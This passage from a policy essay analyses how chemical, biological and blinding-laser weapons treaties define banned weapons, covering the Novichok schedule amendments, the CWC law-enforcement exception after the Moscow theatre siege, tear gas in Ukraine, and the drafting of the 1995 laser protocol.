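The wording of the ban left Syria without the kind of argument Germany had in 1915, when it could point out that a cylinder was not a projectile. The UN Security Council condemned the use of chlorine as a weapon in March 2015, and Russia, Syria's ally, voted in favour. The Trench observes that Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the general purpose criterion, and that this has affected its position on chlorine. But Syria's main defence was to deny carrying out the attacks. The attacks were violations, and better drafting would not have prevented them. They continued for years after the first findings, and the convention's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until April 2021.

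### Novichok

The Novichok case tested the schedules. Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", is a name for several families of nerve agents. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), the Soviet Union developed them in a secret programme called Foliant, and former Soviet scientists date the work to the 1970s. If that date is right, the chemists can't have designed the first Novichoks to avoid the convention's schedules, which didn't exist yet.

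The agents stayed off the lists because the governments that knew about them kept quiet. Western officials had learned of Foliant by the 1990s but did not raise the Novichoks in the negotiations, because they feared exposing their sources and did not want to advertise a new class of poison to anyone who might copy it. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, later published structures for the agents in a memoir. Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* recounts that the OPCW's scientific advisers looked into the subject in 2011 but found nothing they could verify.

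On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The attack also injured police officers. At the end of June, a man in nearby Amesbury and his companion, Dawn Sturgess, fell ill after finding a discarded perfume bottle. Sturgess, who had sprayed the contents on her wrists, died nine days later. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, reportedly one called A-234, and charged two Russian intelligence officers with the Salisbury attack.

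A-234 was not on any schedule, but using it to poison people was already illegal under the general purpose criterion. Russia denied any involvement, a defence that did not depend on the schedules. The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact* reports that Russia's ambassador to the OPCW said the Russian Federation had never had a programme called "novichok". That wording leaves out the Soviet Union, and the Russian outlet Sputnik News criticised NATO's secretary general for confusing it with Russia.

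The gap in the schedules did affect verification. Governments had no specific duty to declare work on Novichoks, and most laboratories lacked the data to recognise one. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two Novichok families to Schedule 1, one of which includes A-234. Russia answered in November with a package of five proposals.

The two sides described the same chemistry in very different ways. The joint proposal took a common molecular core and let four attached groups vary, each with up to ten carbon atoms. Kelle explains how many molecules this covers, even without counting ring-shaped groups. There are 879 possible carbon chains of that size. Two of the positions can hold either a chain or a single hydrogen atom, which makes 880 options each. The other two groups share a nitrogen atom, so their order does not matter, and there are 879 × 880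 ÷ 2 = 386,760 possible pairs. The total is:

880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 300 billion structures

Russia's version of the same two families allowed only one or two carbon atoms per group and covered seven chemicals. Russia objected that the broad version would include molecules of fairly low toxicity, which is probably true. But under the narrow version, a chemist could get around the list by adding a carbon atom or two to a molecule. The joint sponsors accepted covering some less toxic chemicals to make the list harder to evade. This did little harm, because the OPCW's advisers had found no commercial sources or current uses for any of these families.

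Russia's other three proposals went beyond the joint text. One added a single further Novichok, and another added two families of carbamates, nerve agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War. The last covered 14 chemicals that some publications had linked to Novichoks, but the OPCW's staff found that these did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. The organisation's Executive Council endorsed the joint proposal in January 2019 and rejected the Russian package in February. In April Russia objected to the joint proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian one, so both went to the full membership. Russia dropped the 14 disputed chemicals in September, and the members adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. These changes, the first ever made to the schedules, took effect in June 2020.

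States now had to declare facilities that worked with the new chemicals and open them to inspection. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine remained exempt, as did facilities that no longer existed. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that in April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia had announced that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where the Novichok work reportedly began.

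The members added Russia's additional Novichok to the schedules as a single molecule, without its close relatives. They left out a similar family that Mirzayanov had described, along with many carbamates. They also added no precursors, since all the new entries went into the part of Schedule 1 that lists finished agents. Someone buying ingredients for a Novichok would therefore attract attention only if those ingredients were already listed for another reason. In April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz warned that the missing relatives were dangerous loopholes and urged the members to close them.

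In August 2020, less than three months after the amended list took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW confirmed in October that the poison was a nerve agent similar to the Novichoks on Schedule 1, but it was not on any schedule. Kelle notes that it combined structural features of two of the new entries. That description seems to fit the missing family that Costanzi and Koblentz had pointed out four months before the attack.

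Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) explains that the general purpose criterion covered this agent too. The dispute was therefore again about facts. Russia invited an OPCW team to help clarify what had happened, but the visit never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states put formal questions to Russia, which replied with a long file of documents that did not answer them. Kelle doubted that a compulsory inspection would have proved who was responsible, and expected a request for one to divide the members further.

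### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This purpose test is close to the one in the chemical treaty, but the biological treaty has no schedules and no equivalent of the OPCW to carry out inspections and apply the test.

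The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the treaty and ratified it, then expanded a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the programme operated under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992. A team led by Meselson, who had argued for a simple "no gas" rule during the Vietnam War, later traced the victims to a narrow strip of land downwind of the facility. According to The Trench, a Russian ambassador still formally declared at a closed session of the treaty's 1996 review conference that the Russian Federation had never produced or stockpiled biological weapons.

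The Soviet programme violated the treaty on an enormous scale, but it did not change its meaning. Nobody argued that the wording allowed tonnes of weaponised anthrax, which is why the government had to hide the programme. Inspectors with a right to visit might have made hiding it much harder.

A dispute in 2001 concerned the wording itself. That September, The New York Times revealed three secret American biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment, to see whether terrorists could do the same. The Pentagon also planned to reproduce a genetically modified strain of anthrax created by Russian scientists, to test the American vaccine against it. American officials said all three projects were defensive and therefore legal.

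The bomblet was the hardest of the three to defend. The treaty's exception for protective purposes applies to agents and toxins. A separate clause bans weapons and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", with no exception for protective work. A critic could say that a copy of a germ bomb has the design of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it. A defender could reply that the Americans designed their copy to study a threat, not for hostile purposes. Both readings are plausible, and no institution had the job of choosing between them. An outsider would also have struggled to tell these projects apart from the early stages of a weapons programme. Two months earlier the United States had rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that it would do little to detect cheating and would put defence and commercial secrets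 at risk. The Trench still listed verification among the treaty's unresolved problems in 2025.

### Can anyone verify a purpose?

A purpose test is open to the objection that inspectors can't observe intent. The "types and quantities" requirement gets around this only when hostile holdings look different from peaceful ones, as with a warehouse full of sarin. It doesn't work for chlorine, which is widely used, or for the tiny amount of nerve agent needed for an assassination. It also helps little with defensive research, because testing a defence may require a sample of the agent it is meant to stop. Kelle adds that officials who are not chemists may struggle even to tell whether a substance belongs to a scheduled family, let alone what its owner means to do with it.

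A list avoids the question of intention, but if the convention had relied on lists alone, the Novichok agent used in Salisbury would have been outside the ban until June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The one used on Navalny would have been outside it even then. A government that wanted new weapons would also know exactly which molecules to avoid. To update a list, governments must agree and publish the chemistry of the poison they are worried about. That gives people who know about a new agent a reason to keep it off the list, as Western governments did in the 1990s.

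The Chemical Weapons Convention's combination of a purpose test and schedules of listed chemicals seems better than either part alone. The purpose test makes unlisted agents illegal from the day someone invents them, and the schedules give inspectors a manageable set of places to look. The weak point is that only the purpose test covers the chemicals that fall outside routine inspection. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but nobody did so in the convention's first 25 years.

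Kelle also worries that governments may think the criterion covers only war between states, which is mostly what the negotiators of the 1980s had in mind. If governments come to treat assassination by nerve agent as a separate problem, the norm could weaken while the text stays the same. Kelle recommends that members formally reaffirm that the criterion applies beyond war between states.

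## Tear gas and incapacitating drugs: the law-enforcement exception for chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Police in many countries use tear gas, so a treaty without this exception would probably have attracted fewer members. But the drafters never defined law enforcement, and the wording covers more than tear gas and riots. Members have argued ever since about which other chemicals and uses it allows, especially after Russian special forces released an anaesthetic into a theatre full of hostages.

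### What the convention leaves undefined

Three clauses decide whether a government may use tear gas or a similar chemical:

- Article II, in the text that the OPCW publishes, defines a riot control agent. It is any chemical outside the schedules that can rapidly cause "sensory irritation or disabling physical effects which disappear within a short time" after exposure ends.
- Article I forbids members to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare".
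- Article II also lists law enforcement, including domestic riot control, among the permitted purposes for toxic chemicals.

The convention defines a riot control agent fairly precisely, by its effects and by excluding any chemical on the schedules, however mild. But the convention doesn't define "method of warfare" or "law enforcement".

Meselson and Perry Robinson (1994), in *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention*, pointed out the problem three years before the treaty took effect. They asked, "Whose law? What law? Enforcement where? By whom?" They also noticed that, for law enforcement other than riot control, the convention rules out Schedule 1 chemicals but does not specify which others governments may use. Governments must tell the OPCW which riot control agents they hold, such as tear gas, but not which other law-enforcement chemicals, so a government could keep secret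 a stronger drug it held for a commando unit.

The negotiators left these gaps partly because they ran out of time. An earlier draft by their chairman had permitted "domestic law enforcement and domestic riot control". Some governments, well short of a majority, wanted to protect uses of disabling chemicals that went beyond ordinary policing. Others wanted to rule out anything like the American use of tear gas in Vietnam, and one needed to protect its use of toxic chemicals to execute prisoners. Facing an August 1992 deadline, the negotiators settled on wording that all of them could accept. In the final text, "domestic" applies only to riot control, which leaves room to argue that soldiers can enforce the law abroad. The American statute implementing the convention counts "imposition of capital punishment" as a law-enforcement purpose.

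Someone could also argue that, because the drafters gave riot control agents their own, narrower ban on use in war, the general purpose criterion does not apply to them. Soldiers could then use tear gas in any situation between a domestic riot and outright combat. Meselson and Perry Robinson thought it more plausible that the drafters had added the separate ban as insurance. The general rule already covers tear gas, because the convention's definition of a toxic chemical includes chemicals that cause only "temporary incapacitation".

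The choice between these readings affects what armies may stockpile. Meselson and Perry Robinson gave the example of a 105-millimetre artillery shell filled with CS, the tear gas that American forces used in Vietnam. Under the general rule, a government must declare and destroy such a shell unless it is willing to claim that it uses artillery for law enforcement. They urged the commission preparing for the treaty's start to settle the question, and warned that there might be no later opportunity.

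### Executive Order 11850

The United States already had a policy on tear gas in war when it joined the convention. In April 1975, two days before the country ratified the Geneva Protocol, President Gerald Ford signed the order that Ford (1975), in *Executive Order 11850*, entitled a renunciation of "certain uses" of herbicides and riot control agents. Ford gave up first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and immediately around American bases. This ruled out spraying enemy crops first, as American forces had done in Vietnam. He also gave up first use of riot control agents, "except in defensive military modes to save lives such as":

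- controlling riots in areas under American military control, including riots by prisoners of war
- responding to attackers who use civilians as a screen, where gas could reduce civilian casualties
- rescuing downed aircrews, passengers and escaping prisoners in remote areas
- protecting convoys behind the front from civil disturbances, terrorists and paramilitary groups

Any such use needs the president's approval in advance. The order introduces these uses with "such as", so they are only examples, and a president could approve another use that was defensive and meant to save lives. Even so, the order is much narrower than American practice in that war.

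The Chemical Weapons Convention has no exception for defensive or life-saving uses in war. Using tear gas to stop a riot in a prison camp is close to policing, but using it on enemy troops surrounding a downed pilot is much harder to call law enforcement. An American lawyer would have to argue instead that using gas in a rescue is not a "method of warfare".

The Senate responded to this conflict by attaching a condition to its consent to ratification in 1997. The condition, reproduced in Arms Control Law's *‘Tear-gas’* (2020), required the president to certify that the convention did not restrict American use of riot control agents, even against combatants, in three kinds of operation: peacekeeping with the host country's consent, peacekeeping with Security Council authority to use force, and peacetime military operations in a conflict to which the United States was not a party. The Senate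 also barred the president from changing or abolishing Ford's order. The convention forbids reservations to its main text, but Arms Control Law argues that the condition amounts to one.

In 2006 a Pentagon official, Joseph Benkert, took the American position further. Quoting a recent defence act, he told a Senate subcommittee that under American policy "riot control agents are not chemical weapons". The convention exempts tear gas only while someone intends it for a permitted purpose, but this redefinition exempts the chemical itself, even on a battlefield. According to Arms Control Law, no other member holds this view.

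American forces have used the exception much less than the policy would allow. In August 1997, four months after the convention took effect, American helicopters dropped tear gas on a hostile crowd in the Bosnian town of Brčko while peacekeepers were evacuating international police. American troops used it again near Bijeljina a few days later. Other governments were uneasy, and some became reluctant to deploy tear gas on United Nations missions or export it to partners for peacekeeping. In 2003 President George W. Bush authorised riot control agents in Iraq for situations such as rioting by civilians. The Pentagon called this legal, but the Arms Control Association's *Military Authorized to Use Riot Control Agents in Iraq* reports that many experts said using them in a military operation would violate the convention.

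Two years later, employees of the security company Blackwater released CS over a Baghdad checkpoint. FAS's *Army Manual Describes Doctrine on Riot Control Agents* called this odd because American doctrine reserves the decision to use such agents in war almost entirely to the president. In 2020, Arms Control Law reported no known further use by the American military itself after Bosnia. The restraint seems to come more from allies' discomfort and the need for presidential approval than from American legal policy, under which a future president could use these agents much more freely.

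### The Moscow theatre siege

In October 2002 armed Chechen separatists held about 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. On 26 October Russian special forces released a secret chemical into the building, probably containing derivatives of fentanyl, a powerful opioid that doctors use in anaesthesia. Once it had sedated the people inside, the troops stormed the theatre and shot all the separatists. They freed most of the hostages, but the chemical killed more than 120 hostages and left many others with long-term health problems, according to *Central Nervous System-Acting Chemical Agent (CNSAC) Weapons* (Crowley and Dando, 2024).

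The drug was clearly a toxic chemical under the convention. It was not a riot control agent, because it sedated people instead of irritating their eyes and throats, and its effects did not pass quickly. But the convention permits "law enforcement including" riot control, which suggests that riot control is only one example. Rescuing hostages from gunmen in a country's own capital is law enforcement on almost any definition. The remaining limit was that the "types and quantities" of a chemical must be consistent with its purpose, but the convention doesn't explain which types are consistent with law enforcement. Russia maintained in 2018 that aerosols of such drugs for law enforcement were "not regulated" by the convention.

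A research programme could rely on the same argument. The convention bans developing toxic chemicals for war but allows it for purposes such as law enforcement and medicine, and the same sedatives might interest an army, a hostage-rescue team or a hospital. Scientists could look for the fastest-acting opioid, turn it into an aerosol and design a device to spread it, all in the name of law enforcement. Their government would not have to tell the OPCW what the drug was, and would already have done most of the work if it later wanted a weapon of war.

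Several governments took an interest in such drugs. The Russian Federation's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021) cites a 2000 Pennsylvania State University report that assessed sedatives, opioids, antidepressants and other drugs as possible "calmatives". The Pennsylvania report sorted 32 chemicals with potential as "non-lethal" weapons into about ten classes. In 2012 Britain's Royal Society noted "indications of interest among a number of States" in incapacitating chemicals. Some governments then began to rule them out. Since 2013 the United States has stated that it does not develop, produce, stockpile or use them. In the same year Germany and Switzerland declared that the only toxic chemicals their laws allowed for law enforcement were riot control agents.

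Supporters want these weapons for extreme cases in which police must disable a group of people at once and would otherwise have to shoot. Nobody knows how many hostages would have died in Moscow in an assault without the drug, so the death toll alone does not show that using it was the wrong choice. But the toll is strong evidence against the claim that such drugs are non-lethal. The British Medical Association concluded in 2007 that no drug could incapacitate people in a tactical situation without a risk of death, and that none was likely to in the foreseeable future. It also considered getting the right dose to the right people almost impossible.

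Crowley and Dando also worry about what happens after a government adopts such a weapon. An anti-terrorist unit may get it first, but other police forces and then the army may follow. Troops can use it to make people easier to shoot, as they did in Moscow. A law-enforcement programme could also hide an offensive one.

### The 2021 decision

A group of OPCW members led by Australia, Switzerland and the United States spent several years trying to close this gap. In 2015, 23 governments asked all members to state their position on the law-enforcement use of drugs that act on the central nervous system. From 2018 the discussion focused on aerosols. The group then drafted a decision, which had 32 sponsors by March 2021. The Executive Council sent it to the full conference that month.

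The conference adopted the decision on 1 December 2021 by 85 votes to 10, far above the required two-thirds of members present and voting. OPCW (2021) lists 52 co-sponsors, including Germany, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States was the only permanent member of the Security Council to co-sponsor it. China, Iran and Russia were among those voting against. But 98 of the OPCW's 193 members abstained or did not vote. Some abstainers objected to deciding anything by majority instead of by consensus.

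The OPCW's decision, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), starts from the types-and-quantities rule. It then draws on the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board, which had concluded that these drugs are not riot control agents because they act mainly on the brain and spinal cord and do more than irritate the senses for a short time.

This conclusion was not enough on its own, because the convention permits law enforcement in general and not only riot control. The decision therefore also relies on the board's finding that the drugs can have "a very low safety margin" as aerosols. An anaesthetist gives one patient a measured dose of fentanyl and watches the patient's breathing, but an aerosol spreads unevenly through a room, and people react differently to the same amount. The police also need it to work before armed captors can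 respond, which requires a higher dose. The board noted that past use of such aerosols in law enforcement had caused deaths and permanent harm. The conference therefore concluded that using these drugs as aerosols is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes".

Under the decision, munitions and devices "specifically designed" to harm people with such aerosols are chemical weapons, so members have to declare and destroy them. The decision doesn't restrict tear gas, so the United States could sponsor the decision without giving up anything Executive Order 11850 allows.

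Crowley and Dando support the decision, which rules out the method used in Moscow, but they list several ways around it. It applies to aerosols, which are suspensions of fine particles or droplets, so it may not cover a drug delivered as a true gas or in a dart. It covers only drugs that act on the central nervous system, so someone could develop a weapon that disables people in another way. The words "specifically designed" may also exempt ordinary equipment, such as an air blower, used to spread a drug.

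### Russia's objections and the sponsors' answer

Russia had objected in March 2021 that the draft neither listed the chemicals it covered nor gave criteria for identifying them. It called the term "CNS-acting chemical" artificial, because the nervous system connects the brain to every organ, so any chemical that affects the senses also involves the brain. It added that police normally spread tear gas as an aerosol too, so the rule could affect permitted riot control agents. Russia also argued that the rule was too vague for members to apply consistently and would make it easy for them to accuse one another of breaking it.

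Russia also objected that no international treaty defines "law enforcement purposes". It concluded that what these purposes are and how to pursue them is each government's "strictly internal affair". It argued that taking a tool away from anti-terrorist forces would have consequences, because only an inhaled chemical can disable people quickly and reversibly.

Russia's third objection was procedural. It argued that the decision would create new duties, because members would have to change their laws and police regulations to comply. New duties would require an amendment, which each member would have to ratify. In Russia's view, an "understanding" could only interpret rules already in the treaty, and only if the parties agreed on the interpretation. Russia pointed out that the 32 sponsors were a small minority of the membership.

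Russia proposed a different order of work. Members would first clean up the list of 59 chemicals that governments had declared as riot control agents. According to Russia, the OPCW's scientific advisers had found in 2014 that only 17 of them met the convention's definition. Members would then define the disputed terms, compile a list of banned drugs, agree how to divide the work with the United Nations bodies that control narcotics, and finally amend the convention.

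Some of these objections are weak. Russia warned of serious harm to medicine and industry, but the decision covers only law enforcement, not other permitted purposes. It also explicitly distinguishes the banned drugs from riot control agents, which answers the objection about tear gas. If every government could define law enforcement for itself, other members could not enforce any limit on the exception.

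Russia was right, however, that the decision does not define the chemicals it covers. Crowley and Dando make the same criticism and want the OPCW to publish an indicative list of drugs and chemical families. Such a list would help governments apply the rule without limiting it to the chemicals named, whereas the closed list that Russia wanted would have let chemists look for a drug that was not on it.

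The sponsors replied that the decision imposed nothing new. *OPCW* (Quinn, 2021), a summary of the conference, quotes South Korea's delegate as saying that the decision "does not create any obligations" and only identifies a common understanding of the convention. If the convention already required a chemical's type to suit its purpose, and opioid aerosols are too dangerous for policing, then they were never legal. Crowley and Dando also hold that the decision clarified an existing ban. China, Iran, Russia and Syria rejected this view in a joint statement, declaring that the conference had exceeded its powers and that the decision had no legal effect.

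The sponsors' reply answers the objection about amendments, but it weakens the decision against governments that disagree. If the decision only interprets the convention, a member that reads the convention differently can claim to be complying with it. The sponsors still have the better case, since the convention empowers the conference to decide questions about the treaty, and their reasoning follows from the types-and-quantities rule. The decision narrows the exception for every government that accepts it. It is too early to tell whether it will restrain the others, because in 2024 Moscow was still the only well-documented large operation with such a weapon.

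### Tear gas in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested the ban on tear gas in combat. Ukraine reported in November 2026 that it had documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022 of Russian forces using munitions containing riot control agents or other toxic chemicals. In about 3,000 cases, troops needed medical attention, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). Russian soldiers have reportedly dropped or thrown gas grenades into trenches and shelters, then attacked the Ukrainians with conventional weapons as they came out. American forces used tear gas in much the same way in Vietnam.

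International laboratories have examined only a small part of this evidence. In November 2024 the OPCW confirmed for the first time that CS was present in an area of active fighting in Ukraine. A second report, summarised in the French Foreign Ministry's *Ukraine* (2025), confirmed a riot control agent in three incidents near the villages of Marivka and Illinka in October 2024. Most of Ukraine's cases are much harder to check. Ukraine (2025) told the OPCW that the type of munition was unspecified in the "overwhelming majority" of the 9,905 cases it had recorded by then. The laboratory results make it very likely that soldiers have used tear gas in combat more than once, but they can't confirm Ukraine's total.

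The laboratories also did not establish who used the gas. Ukraine investigated that itself, with technical help from the OPCW, focusing on an attack on 20 September 2024. It concluded that a Russian drone had dropped a Russian-made CS grenade on a border guards' observation post near Illinka. Its evidence included a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. The OPCW confirmed CS in samples from the scene and found that Ukraine's procedures for handling evidence met its standards. But *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) stresses that the OPCW has not itself attributed the full range of reported attacks to Russia. On 19 November Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian regimental commander as a suspect in at least seven such attacks.

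In a joint statement on 25 November 2026, non-proliferation officials of 34 governments and the EU demanded that Russia stop using tear gas and other toxic chemicals in combat (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*). The signatories named in Nasz Dziennik's *Ponad 30 państw potępiło Rosję za stosowanie zakazanych środków chemicznych* (2026) do not include the United States, although in May 2024 it had accused Russia of using such chemicals.

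Russia denies using illegal munitions. Its ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, claimed that the Ukrainian report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). But the UK (2024) told the OPCW that a reporter for the state broadcaster Russia Today had presented footage of Russian forces dropping a "gas grenade" on Ukrainian troops, and a British minister later referred to Russia's "public admission" that it used riot control agents on the battlefield.

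Russia accuses Ukraine of the same conduct. RIA Novosti's *Россия передает ОЗХО данные о применении ВСУ химикатов, рассказал постпред* (2026) reported that Tarabrin told the OPCW conference on 24 November that Russia regularly recorded Ukrainian use of riot control agents and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Chloropicrin is on Schedule 3, so it can't count as a riot control agent. The United States had accused Russia of using it in 2024. Russia has asked the OPCW to send experts to help it investigate, according to Sputnik's *莫斯科正在与禁化武组织积极开展合作以调查乌方使用有毒物质的情况* (2026).

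Russia has accused Ukraine of using riot control agents, and so treats their use in battle as a violation. It has not publicly argued that dropping a gas grenade on a trench is law enforcement, and no plausible reading of the exception would cover it. Russia did challenge the convention's meaning in the dispute over opioid aerosols, and the other members responded by narrowing the exception. The dispute in Ukraine is over who used the gas, and a better definition would not stop either side from using it.

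The response so far has come mainly from individual governments. Britain imposed sanctions on Russia's chemical defence troops, their commander and two of their laboratories, as Chemistry World reported. The countries that signed the November statement asked the OPCW to use its own mechanisms to identify the perpetrators, two years after its laboratories first confirmed the gas.

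## The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna banned blinding laser weapons, which armies had built but barely used. The ban is the fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it restricts. The protocol took effect in July 1998, and 109 states have joined, according to a UN status list for the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*.

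The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon mainly by the holder's purpose. The laser protocol instead bans only laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The earliest, much broader proposals would have banned the act of blinding.

### From banning blinding to banning a weapon

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland unsuccessfully asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), Doswald-Beck recalls that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. She was a lawyer at the ICRC and witnessed the later negotiations firsthand.

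The US Army considered blinding lasers legal. Its lawyers gave their reasons in a memorandum that the ICRC later republished as *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988). They argued that soldiers may lawfully kill each other, and that no rule requires wounds to heal by the end of the war. Bullets, mines and shell fragments also blind people, and kill them more often than a laser would. The lawyers also thought a ban would be inconsistent, because a laser rangefinder aimed at a tank could lawfully blind the soldiers riding on it, but aiming a laser at a soldier walking ten metres away would be illegal.

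In *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), Human Rights Watch replied that blinding would not replace killing, because troops would probably shoot the people they had blinded. The ICRC argued that blindness is worse than most war wounds, since it is permanent and removes most of a person's sensory information. Just Security's later commentary, *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?*, calls the ICRC's view of disabled people outdated and points out that the protocol does not forbid lasers that kill.

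Supporters of a ban got their chance in 1995, when governments met to review the 1980 convention. The governments had called the conference to strengthen the rules on landmines, and only persistent Swedish pressure left room for a protocol on lasers. In August 1994, during the preparations, Sweden proposed a ban on using lasers against people "with the intention or expected result of seriously damaging the eyesight of persons". The ICRC's version did not mention intention. Its first sentence, "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", covered any weapon, including those not yet invented.

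Several governments were willing to ban blinding with lasers, but not blinding in general. In January 1995 the chairman of the preparatory talks therefore circulated a draft with three parts. The first banned a kind of conduct, the use of laser beams that could cause permanent blindness "against the eyesight of persons as a method of warfare". The second banned a kind of weapon, lasers "primarily designed to blind". The third exempted blinding that happened as a side effect of legitimate laser use.

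The United States was the only country to oppose any protocol at that stage. It changed its position after Human Rights Watch exposed ten American laser weapon programmes and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. On 1 September, three weeks before the Vienna conference, Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision". American delegates brought this wording to Vienna, where it became the core of the ban.

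### The dispute over "specifically designed"

The delegates disagreed about what "specifically" meant. The Americans said several times that a weapon would be illegal even if blinding was only one of its functions. The French understood the word to mean "exclusively". The British preferred "primarily", as in the chairman's draft.

A laser rifle built both to jam night sights and to blind soldiers would be legal under the French reading, because it has another function. Under the British wording, its legality would depend on which function is the main one. It would be illegal under the American reading.

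The ICRC's delegate argued that a ban should not depend on a word that was ambiguous and would be hard to translate, and urged the conference to write the American explanation into the text. The delegates agreed, and the final *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

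This wording avoids the weakness of the "sole object" test in the 1899 Hague Declaration, because a manufacturer can't make a blinding laser legal by adding a second function.

A manufacturer can deny that blinding is one of its weapon's functions at all. In a 1994 legal review quoted by Human Rights Watch, the US Army described a rifle-mounted laser as a weapon against optical devices with "an ancillary antipersonnel effect". If blinding is only a side effect, the weapon was not "specifically designed" to blind, as the protocol's ban requires.

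### Protecting ordinary battlefield lasers

The chairman's ban on conduct caused more trouble. Armies routinely use lasers to measure the distance to a target or mark it for a guided bomb, and these can blind anyone who looks into the beam. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face war-crimes charges. Britain said it would have to restrict its normal use of lasers, which would make its other weapons less accurate. The chairman's exemption for side effects did not reassure either government.

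The Americans also rejected as ambiguous the phrase "method of warfare", which had already caused them difficulty in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Human Rights Watch thought the phrase would protect soldiers, because it would ban the common and systematic use of lasers to blind without covering accidents with rangefinders.

Germany said the conference should worry about potential victims of blinding rather than potential war criminals. It proposed a ban on ordering the use of lasers "for the purpose of blinding a person permanently". Some delegates objected that intention is hard to prove, but the ICRC and the chairman pointed out that criminal courts already deal with intention. China thought the German text was too weak because it would not cover a soldier who blinded people on his own initiative.

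A few delegations settled the matter in informal talks on the evening of 3 October. The protocol requires governments to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness when they use laser systems, including by training their forces, but it doesn't ban all use of lasers to blind. Doswald-Beck reasonably reads this as barring commanders from ordering troops to blind people with lasers, though the text doesn't state this outright. The negotiators had replaced a bright line with a standard that leaves each army to judge what is feasible.

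### The other limits in the text

In the protocol, "unenhanced vision" means sight with the naked eye or with "corrective eyesight devices", which the American delegation explained as glasses and contact lenses. The ban therefore doesn't cover a weapon designed to blind people only when they look through binoculars or a gunsight. The delegation said it wanted to exclude systems for countering enemy optics from the ban. Human Rights Watch called the phrase "particularly telling and objectionable", and noted that American officials had made no such distinction when they condemned Soviet laser weapons in the 1980s.

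The protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible loss of vision that is "seriously disabling", which it equates with visual acuity below 20/200, "measured using both eyes". A person with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see at 200 feet. Austria suggested this figure, while the United States wanted 20/400, which would have required a more severe loss.

Professor Marshall, a specialist on laser injuries, told delegates that the scale was unsuitable. It measures how blurred a person's vision is, and the World Health Organization drew on its work with cataracts for its definitions. A laser destroys parts of the retina, and can destroy central vision while leaving peripheral vision intact. Marshall recommended describing what the victim could no longer do, without using a number. Some delegations insisted on a number so that they could tell whether someone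 had broken the rule, and one added that its weapons designers needed it too. Taken literally, the test also seems to exclude a soldier who loses one eye but still sees well with the other.

Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The conference dropped the idea but accepted an Austrian proposal to ban transfers. A government may therefore develop, build and stockpile blinding lasers as long as it does not use or transfer them.

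The protocol also has no article on when it applies, so it follows the 1980 convention, which covered international armed conflicts. The delegates meant to cover civil wars as well, and the parties amended the convention in 2001 to include them. An Austrian draft would have applied the ban "in all circumstances including armed conflict and times of peace". Seven states preferred a rule of that kind, but the conference did not adopt it. The lack of a peacetime rule matters for many of the later incidents.

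### A soldier with binoculars

The protocol exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military laser use, "including laser systems used against optical equipment". Whether this exemption covers blinding a soldier who is looking through binoculars depends partly on how the binoculars work.

Suppose a soldier watches the battlefield on a screen connected to a camera. An enemy laser aimed at the camera may burn out its sensor, but no laser light reaches the soldier through the screen. If the beam happens to hit the eyes of someone beside the camera, the injury is incidental.

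Suppose the soldier is using ordinary binoculars. The lenses carry the beam into the soldier's eyes, and the binoculars are undamaged. As Doswald-Beck argues, the blindness is "deliberate and direct", because aiming at the binoculars achieves nothing else. The attacker therefore can't credibly claim that the binoculars were the target.

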